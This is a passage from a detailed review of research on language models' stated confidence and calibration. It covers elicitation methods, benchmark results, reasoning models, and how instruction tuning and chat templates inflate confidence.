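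On MedXpertQA, GPT-4.1 was badly overconfident when asked for a single confidence number. It was right 41.7% of the time, and its ECE of 0.564 corresponds to an average confidence of about 98%. When asked for the full distribution, it was still about 29 points too confident.

Wang and colleagues could also look up token probabilities for the open Qwen3 models. On MMLU-Pro, the smaller model, with four billion parameters, had an ECE of 0.259 using the token probability of its answer and 0.323 using P(True), against 0.091 using the full stated distribution. One reason may be that the model finishes reasoning before it writes its answer, so the answer's tokens are highly probable even when the reasoning is unsound. On HotpotQA, however, P(True) ranked the answers of both Qwen3 models slightly better than the stated distribution did, although its calibration was much worse.

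Asking for the full distribution improves results without extra samples or token probabilities, but it makes models write more. They wrote more text for two guesses than for one number, and more again for the full distribution. Wang and colleagues found that a longer and more detailed prompt for a single number didn't do as well, and they credit the improvement to the requirement to produce a distribution. Because that test varied the length of the instructions, it leaves open whether a model that spent equally long reasoning about a single number would do as well.

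### Betting prices and probability intervals

A single number doesn't show whether a question has two good answers or the model knows little about it. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup. England and Wales hosted it together, so a well-informed model might give each 50%, but a model guessing between them might do the same.

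The two kinds of uncertainty have separate prompts. For ambiguity, the model sets a price for a bet on each answer. A winning bet pays one dollar, and the prices must add up to one dollar. This follows the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who defined a probability as the price at which someone would be willing to buy or sell such a bet. The prompt tells the model to allow for different readings of the question, and a program resends the prompt if the prices don't total one dollar. The entropy of the prices measures the ambiguity.

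For lack of knowledge, the model gives a lower and an upper probability for each answer: the smallest value it considers plausible and the largest it considers defensible. The researchers summarise the intervals with

$$U = 1 - \sum_{y} \underline{p}(y)$$

where $\underline{p}(y)$ is the lower probability of answer *y*. If a model gives England at least 45% and Wales at least 40%, *U* is 0.15. If it gives each at least 10%, *U* is 0.80, even though the middle of both intervals might be 50%.

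In an artificial test, GPT-5-mini had to use examples in its prompt to work out a rule for scrambling letters. Some letters in the examples were randomly in lower case, so the exact form of the answer was unpredictable. As the number of examples rose to 80, the model's errors and *U* both fell, but the uncertainty calculated from a single stated confidence stayed high. The researchers count this as a failure of the single stated confidence, which may be too harsh. Their marking ignored case, but if the model took the question to be about the exact string, it was reasonable for it to remain uncertain.

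They used the AUROC to compare the intervals with other designs on real questions with one right answer. The table shows two of their three tests. They kept only the unambiguous questions from AmbigQA, a set of factual questions.

| AUROC | GPT-5: MMLU-Pro | GPT-5: AmbigQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro: MMLU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro: AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer frequency over five samples | 0.765 | 0.588 | 0.638 | 0.558 |
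| One stated number | 0.859 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.669 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.873 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.670 |
| Reasoning first | 0.855 | 0.772 | 0.683 | 0.609 |
| Lower and upper probabilities | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.713 |
| Lowest and highest of five stated numbers | 0.880 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.598 |

The intervals helped Gemini 2.5 Pro by four or five points and made almost no difference to GPT-5. The researchers repeated each 200-question test five times, and the results typically varied by one or two points between runs, so most of the differences among GPT-5's stated confidences are too small to mean much. Running the prompt five times and taking the range of the stated numbers gave GPT-5 its best scores, but on AmbigQA it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro worse scores than asking for a single number.

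Answer frequency does much worse here than a single stated number, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Five samples allow only a handful of different frequencies, and a strong model may well give the same answer all five times, so frequency can't separate its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. The results show that sampling several answers isn't always better than asking the model once how confident it is. The two papers also use different questions, so they don't establish that newer models have become better at stating their confidence. The interval prompt takes about as much compute as other prompts for stated confidence and less than most of the sampling methods.

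*U* measures the model's uncertainty across all the answers, not the chance that the chosen answer is right. Yang, Muandet and colleagues therefore evaluate it by how well it ranks answers and don't report calibration errors. A user would need a set of questions with known answers to convert a *U* of 0.3 into a probability of error.

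## Surveys of recent models' stated confidence

Surveys keep the prompt fixed and vary the model, whereas the studies in the last section mostly varied the prompt. This gives a better idea of what users can expect when they simply ask a model how sure it is. How models rank still depends on the prompt, since Yang, Tsai and Yamada found that wording that helps one model can harm another. Most surveys use only one wording per task and mark short answers against a key. Confidence in longer answers, such as reports or advice, which may be only partly right, is largely untested.

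### ConfidenceBench

In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues tested 13 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They tested GPT-5 at low, standard and high reasoning effort and counted each setting separately, which makes 15 entries. The other models were GPT-5 Mini and Nano, Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Pro Preview. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, have since replaced GPT-5 and Opus 4.6.

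There are 50 questions of each of four types. Spatial questions describe a physical scene, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom. Mathematics questions need several exact steps. Word-lookup questions ask for a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a certain chapter of *Harry Potter*. "Unknowable" questions ask about facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day. The first author wrote all 200 by hand and has kept them private. The models are therefore unlikely to have seen them in training, but outsiders can't check them.

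Each model had to give the letter of its answer and a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that the answer was correct. The prompt defined 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Each model answered every question three times. A refusal counted as a random answer with 25% confidence, so a model couldn't improve its score by refusing hard questions.

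The main measure is the Brier score. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% gets

$$0.25 \times (0.25 - 1)^2 + 0.75 \times (0.25 - 0)^2 = 0.1875$$

and five of the 15 entries did worse than that. This sounds more damning than it is. The random guesser is perfectly calibrated, and because it is wrong three times out of four, its low confidence is usually close to the outcome. A model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% is just as well calibrated, but it gets 0.221. A fairer baseline for each model is therefore the score it would get by stating its own overall accuracy every time, which is $a(1-a)$ for accuracy $a$. The fourth column below gives this figure.

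| Entry | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
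| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The bottom five rows are the entries that scored worse than the random guesser. Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still beat their own baselines, so their confidence carried some information about which answers were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 roughly matched theirs. Only Flash-Lite did much worse than its baseline, because nearly all its confidences were either near 25% or above 80%, and the answers it gave with high confidence were often wrong.

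ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is not the best calibrated. The top of the table is weak support for this, since Gemini and Opus 4.6 have the same Brier score to three decimal places, and by ECE GPT-5 at standard effort is slightly ahead of both. A comparison further down is more convincing. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have almost the same accuracy, but Gemini's calibration error is twice as large. The human result deserves little weight, because it comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question.

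A respondent could also do quite well on this test by recognising the type of question. The volunteer got 88% of the mathematics questions right, 92% of the spatial ones, 56% of the word lookups and 28% of the unknowable ones. Stating the matching percentage as the confidence for each type would give a Brier score of about 0.157, roughly halfway between the 0.208 for a constant stated confidence and the volunteer's 0.105. The four percentages average 66%, not the reported 70.5%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Some of the models' success presumably also comes from recognising question types.

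On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25% confidence but were right far more than a quarter of the time. The wrong options may have been easier to rule out than the author intended. The prompt probably also contributed, since it gives 25 as the number for a guess, and a model that follows the instruction will state 25 even when it has a slight reason to prefer one answer.

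### Hard questions, easy questions and LifeEval

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) preregistered their survey in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, committing to a plan of analysis in advance. They tested eleven models, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones: Claude Haiku 3, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, o3, and Llama 3.1 in two sizes.

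On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Weighting the study's results by the number of questions in each test gives lower figures, about 81% and 72%, but the same gap of nine points. The results differed widely between tests.

| Test | Task | Average accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Judge a supplied answer, wrong about half the time | 52.1% | 68.9% |
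| LifeEval | Predict a person's age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school exam | 58.6% | 84.0% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a passage | 94.4% | 82.0% |
| SciQ | Science exam questions | 96.2% | 91.0% |

The models were overconfident on the four harder tests and underconfident on the two easiest. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the *hard-easy effect*. On the logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3 stated nearly the same average confidence (81% and 82%), so a user could not have told from those figures that Sonnet got 42% right and o3 got 97%.

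These tests differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. In a typical question, they tell the model that an American man has lived at least 25 years, then ask it to guess his age at death and state how certain it is that the guess is within five years of the truth. They vary the person's sex, the minimum age and the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. A one-year margin is much harder to hit than a 20-year one.

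Nobody needs to wait for the man to die. The US Social Security Administration publishes life tables, which give the probability $q_i(s)$ that a person of sex $s$ who reaches age $i$ will die at that age. If $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance that someone who has reached age $a$ lives to age $i$, then a guess of $k$ with a margin of $r$ years is right with probability

$$p(k, r \mid a, s) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\, q_i(s), \qquad S_i(a,s) = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1} \big(1 - q_j(s)\big)$$

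The researchers can therefore compare each stated confidence with a probability instead of a single right-or-wrong verdict. They calculate the probability from 2022 death rates and assume those rates won't change, so a model would score slightly worse if its stated confidence allowed for improvements in medicine.

The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time on average, and most models came within four points of that, so nearly all the calibration error lies in their stated confidence. With a one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average when the true chance was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, they stated 80.5% when the true chance was 92.0%.

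### Confidence that varies too little

The hard-easy effect doesn't need its own explanation, because any respondent whose confidence varies too little will show it. An example is a respondent who gets 50%, 70% and 90% right on three tests but whose confidence varies less than that.

| Accuracy | Stated confidence if it never changes | Gap | Stated confidence if it changes half as much as accuracy | Gap |
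|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | +20 | 60% | +10 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| 90% | 70% | −20 | 80% | −10 |

Neither pattern is overconfident on average. Both show overconfidence on the hard test and underconfidence on the easy one, and a machine that printed "70%" after every answer would show the effect most strongly. In general, if average confidence follows $c = m + b(a - \bar{a})$, where $a$ is the accuracy on a test, $\bar{a}$ its average over all tests and $m$ the average confidence, then

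$$c - a = (m - \bar{a}) - (1-b)(a - \bar{a})$$

When $b$ is below 1, the gap shrinks as the questions get easier and eventually turns negative. In LifeEval, the true chance rises by 82 points from the smallest margin to the largest, while the stated confidence rises by 46, so $b$ is about 0.56. The formula 29% plus 0.56 times the true chance would reproduce both averages above.

Confidence that doesn't respond to difficulty can therefore produce the whole hard-easy pattern. Michael and colleagues largely agree, and consider this the simplest explanation for people too. They measure the effect in LifeEval as the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, which is roughly $1-b$ because the guesses are close to the best possible. Claude Haiku 3 has a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. The slope is 0.604 for GPT-4o and 0.092 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

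The pattern doesn't explain the term $m - \bar{a}$, the average overconfidence of nine points. That figure depends on the mix of tests. With more science questions and fewer logic puzzles, the same models would have looked less overconfident, or even underconfident.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with three to nine billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, and that this makes it harder to train them to report their confidence accurately.

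LifeEval doesn't settle whether models have self-knowledge, because a model can do well by knowing how much human lifespans vary, without being able to spot its own mistakes. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) collected yes-or-no confidence judgments from 20 models on six benchmarks and reports, in its title, a negative result on self-knowledge. It uses "calibration" to mean discrimination, so its calibration scores can't be compared with an ECE.

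### Questions that models have already failed

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test created by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, has 2,500 very difficult questions by subject experts. Its public ranking includes a calibration error based on models' stated confidence. This error resembles the ECE, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. Wikipedia's article on the test reproduces Scale AI's results from February 2026.

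| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro led ConfidenceBench with calibration errors under nine points, but their errors here are about 50. These questions are much harder, so confidence that varies too little would produce some of the difference. The choice of questions also contributes, because the organisers considered a question with an exact answer only if several leading models had got it wrong.

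This would make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 90 right. On a test made up of only the ten questions it missed, its confidence would still be 90% but its accuracy would be zero. The models in the table are mostly newer than those used for the filtering, but models tend to make the same mistakes, so part of the effect should remain. Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because confident right answers get marked wrong. According to the Wikipedia article, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

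The decline in calibration error since the test appeared is not good evidence of better self-assessment either. A model that stated 92% every time would have an error of 87 points at 5% accuracy and 46 points at 46% accuracy. Accuracy has continued to rise, and in Artificial Analysis' August 2026 ranking for *Humanity's Last Exam*, Claude Fable 5 is first with 55.5% and Opus 5 is second with 54.9%. Calibration errors will therefore probably fall further, even if models' stated confidence doesn't change.

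### Do reasoning models state their confidence better?

A *reasoning model* is trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Tian and colleagues found no benefit from prompting ordinary models to reason first, but the resulting reasoning was short and rarely revisited earlier steps.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. Each model rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 combinations of model and test, the reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence. The table shows three of the pairs on NonambigQA, a set of factual questions where reasoning improves accuracy only a little.

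| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (ordinary) | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4 (ordinary) | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 (ordinary) | 51.1% | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 45.2% | 0.288 | 0.743 |

In each pair, the reasoning model got fewer questions right but was better calibrated, so higher accuracy can't explain the better calibration. The AUROC also rose, which would not happen if the model had simply lowered its confidence on every question by the same amount. The improvement is moderate, though. The reasoning models still rarely stated less than 55%, and an ECE around 0.2 is high for questions they got right about half the time.

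Qwen3 should have provided the cleanest comparison, since a user can switch its reasoning on and off without changing the weights. On TriviaQA its ECE falls from 0.207 to 0.063 with reasoning on. But the figures for Qwen3 with reasoning match those for another model, QwQ, in every column on all six tests. One row is probably a copy of the other, so the count of 33 out of 36 may include the same results twice.

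To find out which part of the reasoning matters, Yoon and colleagues edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen and had the model state its confidence again. Cutting the passage in which it explicitly discussed its confidence raised the ECE on TriviaQA only from 0.042 to 0.063. Cutting the passages where it considered another answer or went back on a step raised the ECE to 0.161 and lowered the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.734. The second result is not very surprising, since that cut leaves a one-sided argument for the final answer, which can be expected to lead the model to state high confidence. But it suggests that the stated confidence depends heavily on the text the model has just written.

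Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" made calibration worse but raised the AUROC to 0.837. The model then almost always stated a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and its answers were generally right at 95% and generally wrong at 65%.

Few-shot prompting could produce much of the same benefit. Yoon and colleagues gave three ordinary models a prompt containing three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning on other trivia questions. GLM-4's ECE on NonambigQA dropped from 0.338 to 0.126, and its AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.715. The other two models also improved on both measures, but by less. If the examples ended with a stated confidence, they may also have shown the models that lower figures were acceptable, so the reasoning might not account for all of the improvement.

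Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) were gloomier about reasoning models. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, all since replaced by newer models, often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. The two papers don't really conflict, because Mei and colleagues didn't compare these models with ordinary ones from the same families, which could be even more overconfident.

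They also varied the amount of reasoning in Claude and o3-mini. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and cut the ECE by 5.5. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, accuracy barely rose and the ECE got worse. On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, o3-mini's ECE rose by seven points and Claude's by two. Accuracy on those questions is zero, so the ECE equals the average confidence, and the rise means that more reasoning made the models surer of wrong answers. Yoon and colleagues likewise found that forcing their models to keep reasoning by adding "Wait" did not reliably help. More effort did not always help on ConfidenceBench either, where GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort but was 0.121 at high effort.

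Mei and colleagues also gave the finished reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and told it to look for flaws before stating its confidence in the original answer. This improved the calibration of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini but made Claude more overconfident.

In Michael and colleagues' 2026 survey, the five models they class as reasoning models were much better calibrated than the other six in LifeEval, but only slightly better on ordinary questions. In LifeEval, the reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for the others, and their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, against 0.48. On ordinary questions, the average ECEs were 0.10 against 0.12 on BoolQ and 0.06 against 0.07 on SciQ.

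Memory could explain part of the LifeEval result, because the life tables are public. To check, Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 search all the models' written reasoning for specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of such values in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from o3, but in none from GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 3. Recalling the tables is a good way to answer, but it doesn't show that a model can judge its chances on questions where no such table exists.

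Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no sign of having used the tables, yet its ECE was 0.040, less than half of GPT-4o's 0.085. It is unclear whether reasoning explains this result. On the logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored above 95%, while Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 scored 42% and 45%, close to most of the ordinary models, which suggests that both Claude models ran without their optional extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as an ordinary model, scored 97%. Comparing the reasoning and ordinary models therefore gives only a rough idea of what reasoning does.

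### Developers' own figures

Developers could settle some of these questions, since they can test a model before release with as many prompts as they like. In their 2026 publications, the measurements related to confidence mostly cover wrong answers and refusals to answer. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model makes up factual claims slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it is more accurate overall. Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when it has no sources to consult, and gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

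Neither result measures calibration. Suppose a model answers whenever it puts its chance of being right above 60%, and a later version answers whenever it puts it above 40%. The later version will give more right answers and more wrong ones, even if both versions judge their chances equally well. To compare their judgment, a developer would have to make both models answer every question and state their confidence, then publish the stated confidence alongside the results.

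## Comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning lets a user ask a model how sure it is, but it also seems to distort the reply. A base model's answer probabilities often match its accuracy well, while a tuned model's probabilities and stated confidence both tend to be too high. Comparing the same model before and after tuning is the most direct way to test whether tuning causes this overconfidence.

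In 2023, OpenAI published an early and influential comparison in a pair of calibration plots for GPT-4. The model's answer probabilities matched its accuracy closely before training on human feedback and much less closely afterwards. Outsiders couldn't repeat the test because the base version of GPT-4 isn't public, so Tian and colleagues looked for the same effect in an open model by comparing the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B. On their three sets of factual questions, the chat model's probabilities were generally worse calibrated and worse at ranking answers.

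Both comparisons concern token probabilities, so they don't show what tuning does to stated confidence. They also treat everything after pretraining as a single step. A chat model has different weights from its base model, and it normally also receives prompts in a different format.

### Separating the training from the chat format

That format is the *chat template*, the markup that divides a prompt into user turns and assistant turns. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured its effect separately. The study ran six open models that exist in both base and tuned versions in three ways: the base model, the tuned model with the same plain text, and the tuned model with its chat template. The questions came from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects with four options per question. The first experiment used the probabilities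 of the four letters as the confidence.

| ECE of answer probabilities | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning adds 13.1 points to the calibration error and the template adds another 2.7. Accuracy also rises, by 3.7 and 1.1 points respectively. In the two Llama models, the template raises the calibration error about as much as tuning does, while in the small Qwen model it has almost no effect.

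The paper describes these scores as covering all four options, but they look like scores for the chosen answer alone. A model that is right 58% of the time and puts all its probability on the letter it chooses has a Brier score of 0.42 if only the chosen answer is scored, and 0.21 if the score is averaged over all four options. The small Gemma model, with its chat template, has an accuracy of 58% and a Brier score of 0.416. It must therefore have put close to all its probability on nearly every answer it chose, including the 42% that were wrong.

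### When every option gets a rating

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models for their confidence in three ways: P(True), a percentage from 0 to 100, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They presented each of the four options in turn and asked how confident the model was in it, without having the model pick an answer first. Each question produced four ratings, only one of them for a right answer. These are the results for percentages.

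| Stated percentages | ECE: base | ECE: tuned, plain text | ECE: tuned, template | Brier: base | Brier: tuned, plain text | Brier: tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.348 | 0.649 | 0.513 | 0.317 | 0.599 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.173 | 0.214 | 0.414 | 0.141 | 0.174 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.454 | 0.585 | 0.654 | 0.418 | 0.554 | 0.603 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.404 | 0.584 | 0.676 | 0.338 | 0.500 | 0.637 |
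| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.456 | 0.713 | 0.713 | 0.393 | 0.693 | 0.695 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.521 | 0.547 | 0.677 | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.646 |

Tuning made the percentages worse in all six models. The template by itself lowered the calibration error of the smaller Llama, left that of the smaller Gemma unchanged and raised it in the other four. With P(True), the template helped three models and harmed three.

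These errors are enormous, but much of their size comes from the scoring. If a model gives every option the same confidence $c$, and one option in four is right, then

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \left| c - \tfrac{1}{4} \right|, \qquad \mathrm{BS} = \left(c - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 + \tfrac{3}{16}$$

Assigning 90% to every option gives an ECE of 0.65 and a Brier score of 0.61. Assigning 25% to every option gives an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875, and requires knowing only the number of options. Of the six base models, only the larger Llama has a better Brier score than this, so "better calibrated before tuning" doesn't mean that the base models' percentages were useful. The tuned Gemma with four billion parameters has almost exactly the scores that a constant 96% would give.

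Ratings can be informative even when their Brier score is above 0.1875, because confidence that is too high or too low overall raises the score even if the ranking is good. The larger Llama with its chat template scores 0.250. An average gap of 0.414 accounts for at least 0.414² = 0.171 of that, which leaves no more than about 0.08 for the penalty for mixing right and wrong answers. That penalty would be 0.1875 if the ratings carried no information. The model evidently gave right options much higher confidence than wrong ones, but its confidence in the wrong ones was still far too high.

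With P(True), the base version of the small Gemma has an ECE of 0.021, the lowest of any base model, but its Brier score of 0.188 is no better than the constant's. Its probabilities must all have been near 25%, which is right on average but doesn't help identify the right option. After tuning, its ECE on the same measure rose to 0.578, or 0.655 with the template. The base model's probabilities carried little information, and tuning seems to have moved them from a low default to a high one.

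The comparison is harder to interpret because the appendix prints the confidence prompts only in the form with user and assistant turns. It doesn't show what text the base models received or whether that text included examples, and both matter a great deal for base models.

The researchers also chose each percentage by a corrected score instead of recording the reply a user would have seen. They took the probability of every reply from "0%" to "100%", divided it by the probability of the same reply in a neutral context without the question, and recorded the reply with the largest ratio. This was meant to stop the model from favouring short replies, and it resembles the correction that Zhao and colleagues proposed. Suppose a model gives "95%" a probability of 0.40 with the question and 0.38 without it, and "20%" a probability of 0.02 with the question and 0.01 without it. A user would see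 "95%" twenty times as often as "20%", but the method records "20%" because its ratio is larger. The comparison between base and tuned models may still hold, since the correction applies to both, but the table is only an indirect guide to the percentages that models write.

The results seem to conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that tuned models often state confidences that are better calibrated than their probabilities. Here, the tuned models with templates have an average ECE of 0.22 for answer probabilities and 0.61 for stated percentages, but the two figures appear to be scored differently. For example, a tuned model that picks the right answer 70% of the time and states 90% for any answer it sees has an ECE of 0.20 if only its chosen answers count, which is how Tian and colleagues scored their models. If all four options count, its ECE is 0.65.

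Tian and colleagues compared ways of measuring confidence within one tuned model, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the same measure before and after tuning. A tuned model's stated confidence can be better than its own answer probabilities and still be worse than what the base model provided. Neither paper compares the stated confidence of a base model and its tuned version in the answers they choose, which would matter most to a user.

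### The same answer, shown as the model's own

In the prompts with a chat template, the answer in question normally sits in the assistant's turn, as though the model had just given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer to the user's turn and asked again. Confidence dropped in all six models with all three methods. The researchers call this an "ownership bias". The table gives averages over the six models.

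| | Extra confidence when shown as the model's own | ECE: base model | ECE: shown as its own | ECE: shown as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Words | 26.8 points | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

The effect of presenting an answer as the user's instead of the model's varied widely. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points in the larger Llama and 35 points in the larger Qwen. In one cluster of wrong answers, models put almost no confidence in the answer when it came from the user but up to 60% when it appeared as their own. Confidence across the four options for a question should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total averaged 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's, so changing the speaker reduces the overconfidence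 but doesn't remove it.

When the models rated their confidence in words, presenting the answer as the user's made the tuned models better calibrated than the base models on average. The small Qwen's Brier score fell from 0.476 to 0.060, well below the 0.1875 that a constant rating would score, so its ratings clearly distinguished right options from wrong ones. When the models gave percentages, no tuned model beat a constant rating, even with the answer presented as the user's.

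Kadavath and colleagues' models also had trouble judging their own answers, but those answers differed from the ones they were compared with. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues kept the answers identical in both conditions and changed only their place in the conversation. They suggest that the model implicitly treats its own generation process as reliable, as if there must have been a reason for any answer it gave.

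Such trust would often be justified. With their chat templates, these models pick the right option about 73% of the time, so an answer in the assistant's turn is usually correct. The experiment put each option there, one at a time, including three wrong ones that the model might never have chosen. Some of the extra confidence could therefore be a reasonable response to misleading evidence, and the test would exaggerate the harm that confidence does in ordinary use.

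Further tests with open answers partly meet this objection, since the paper describes those answers as self-generated. On school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without options, showing the answer as the model's own still raised average confidence by 8 to 20 points and the ECE by 6 to 18, depending on the test and method. In GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model tested, this raised confidence in MMLU answers by 8 points with P(True), 11 with percentages and 22 with words. But on the mathematics problems, the ECE of the larger Qwen and Gemma models changed by no more than two points.

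The prompts also differ in wording. Those for percentages and words ask how confident the model is that "your answer" is correct when the answer appears as its own, but refer to "the answer" when it appears as the user's. The opening line also changes, from an instruction to answer the question to an announcement of a question "with answer". Given how much small changes in wording have mattered elsewhere, these differences may explain some of the effect. A cleaner test would use "the answer" in both prompts.

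The effect is the opposite of what sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would produce, and the researchers take this as evidence that sycophancy isn't the main influence. That conclusion seems premature, because nothing in the prompt indicates that the user believes the answer. Someone who wants a second opinion on a model's answer can simply paste it into a new message as something to assess. This won't make the resulting figure reliable, but on these results it will usually be less inflated.

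### Why answer probabilities become too high

Tian and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning encourages a model to put its probability on the most preferred answer, whereas good calibration requires matching the frequencies of the possible answers. This would happen even if the reward accurately reflected correctness. Suppose answer A is right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives A and B in those proportions, it earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 on average. If it always gives A, it earns 0.60. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time. The probability then describes how often the model will choose A and is no longer a reliable forecast of whether A is right.

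Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, propose a related explanation called *preference collapse*. Consider a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ from the training on human preferences. If 70% of people would prefer the first, a model that reflected their preferences would give it 70% of the probability shared by the two. In practice, the model tends to go further:

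$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for a response and the right-hand side is the share of people who prefer $y_w$. Xiao and colleagues argue that the habit carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

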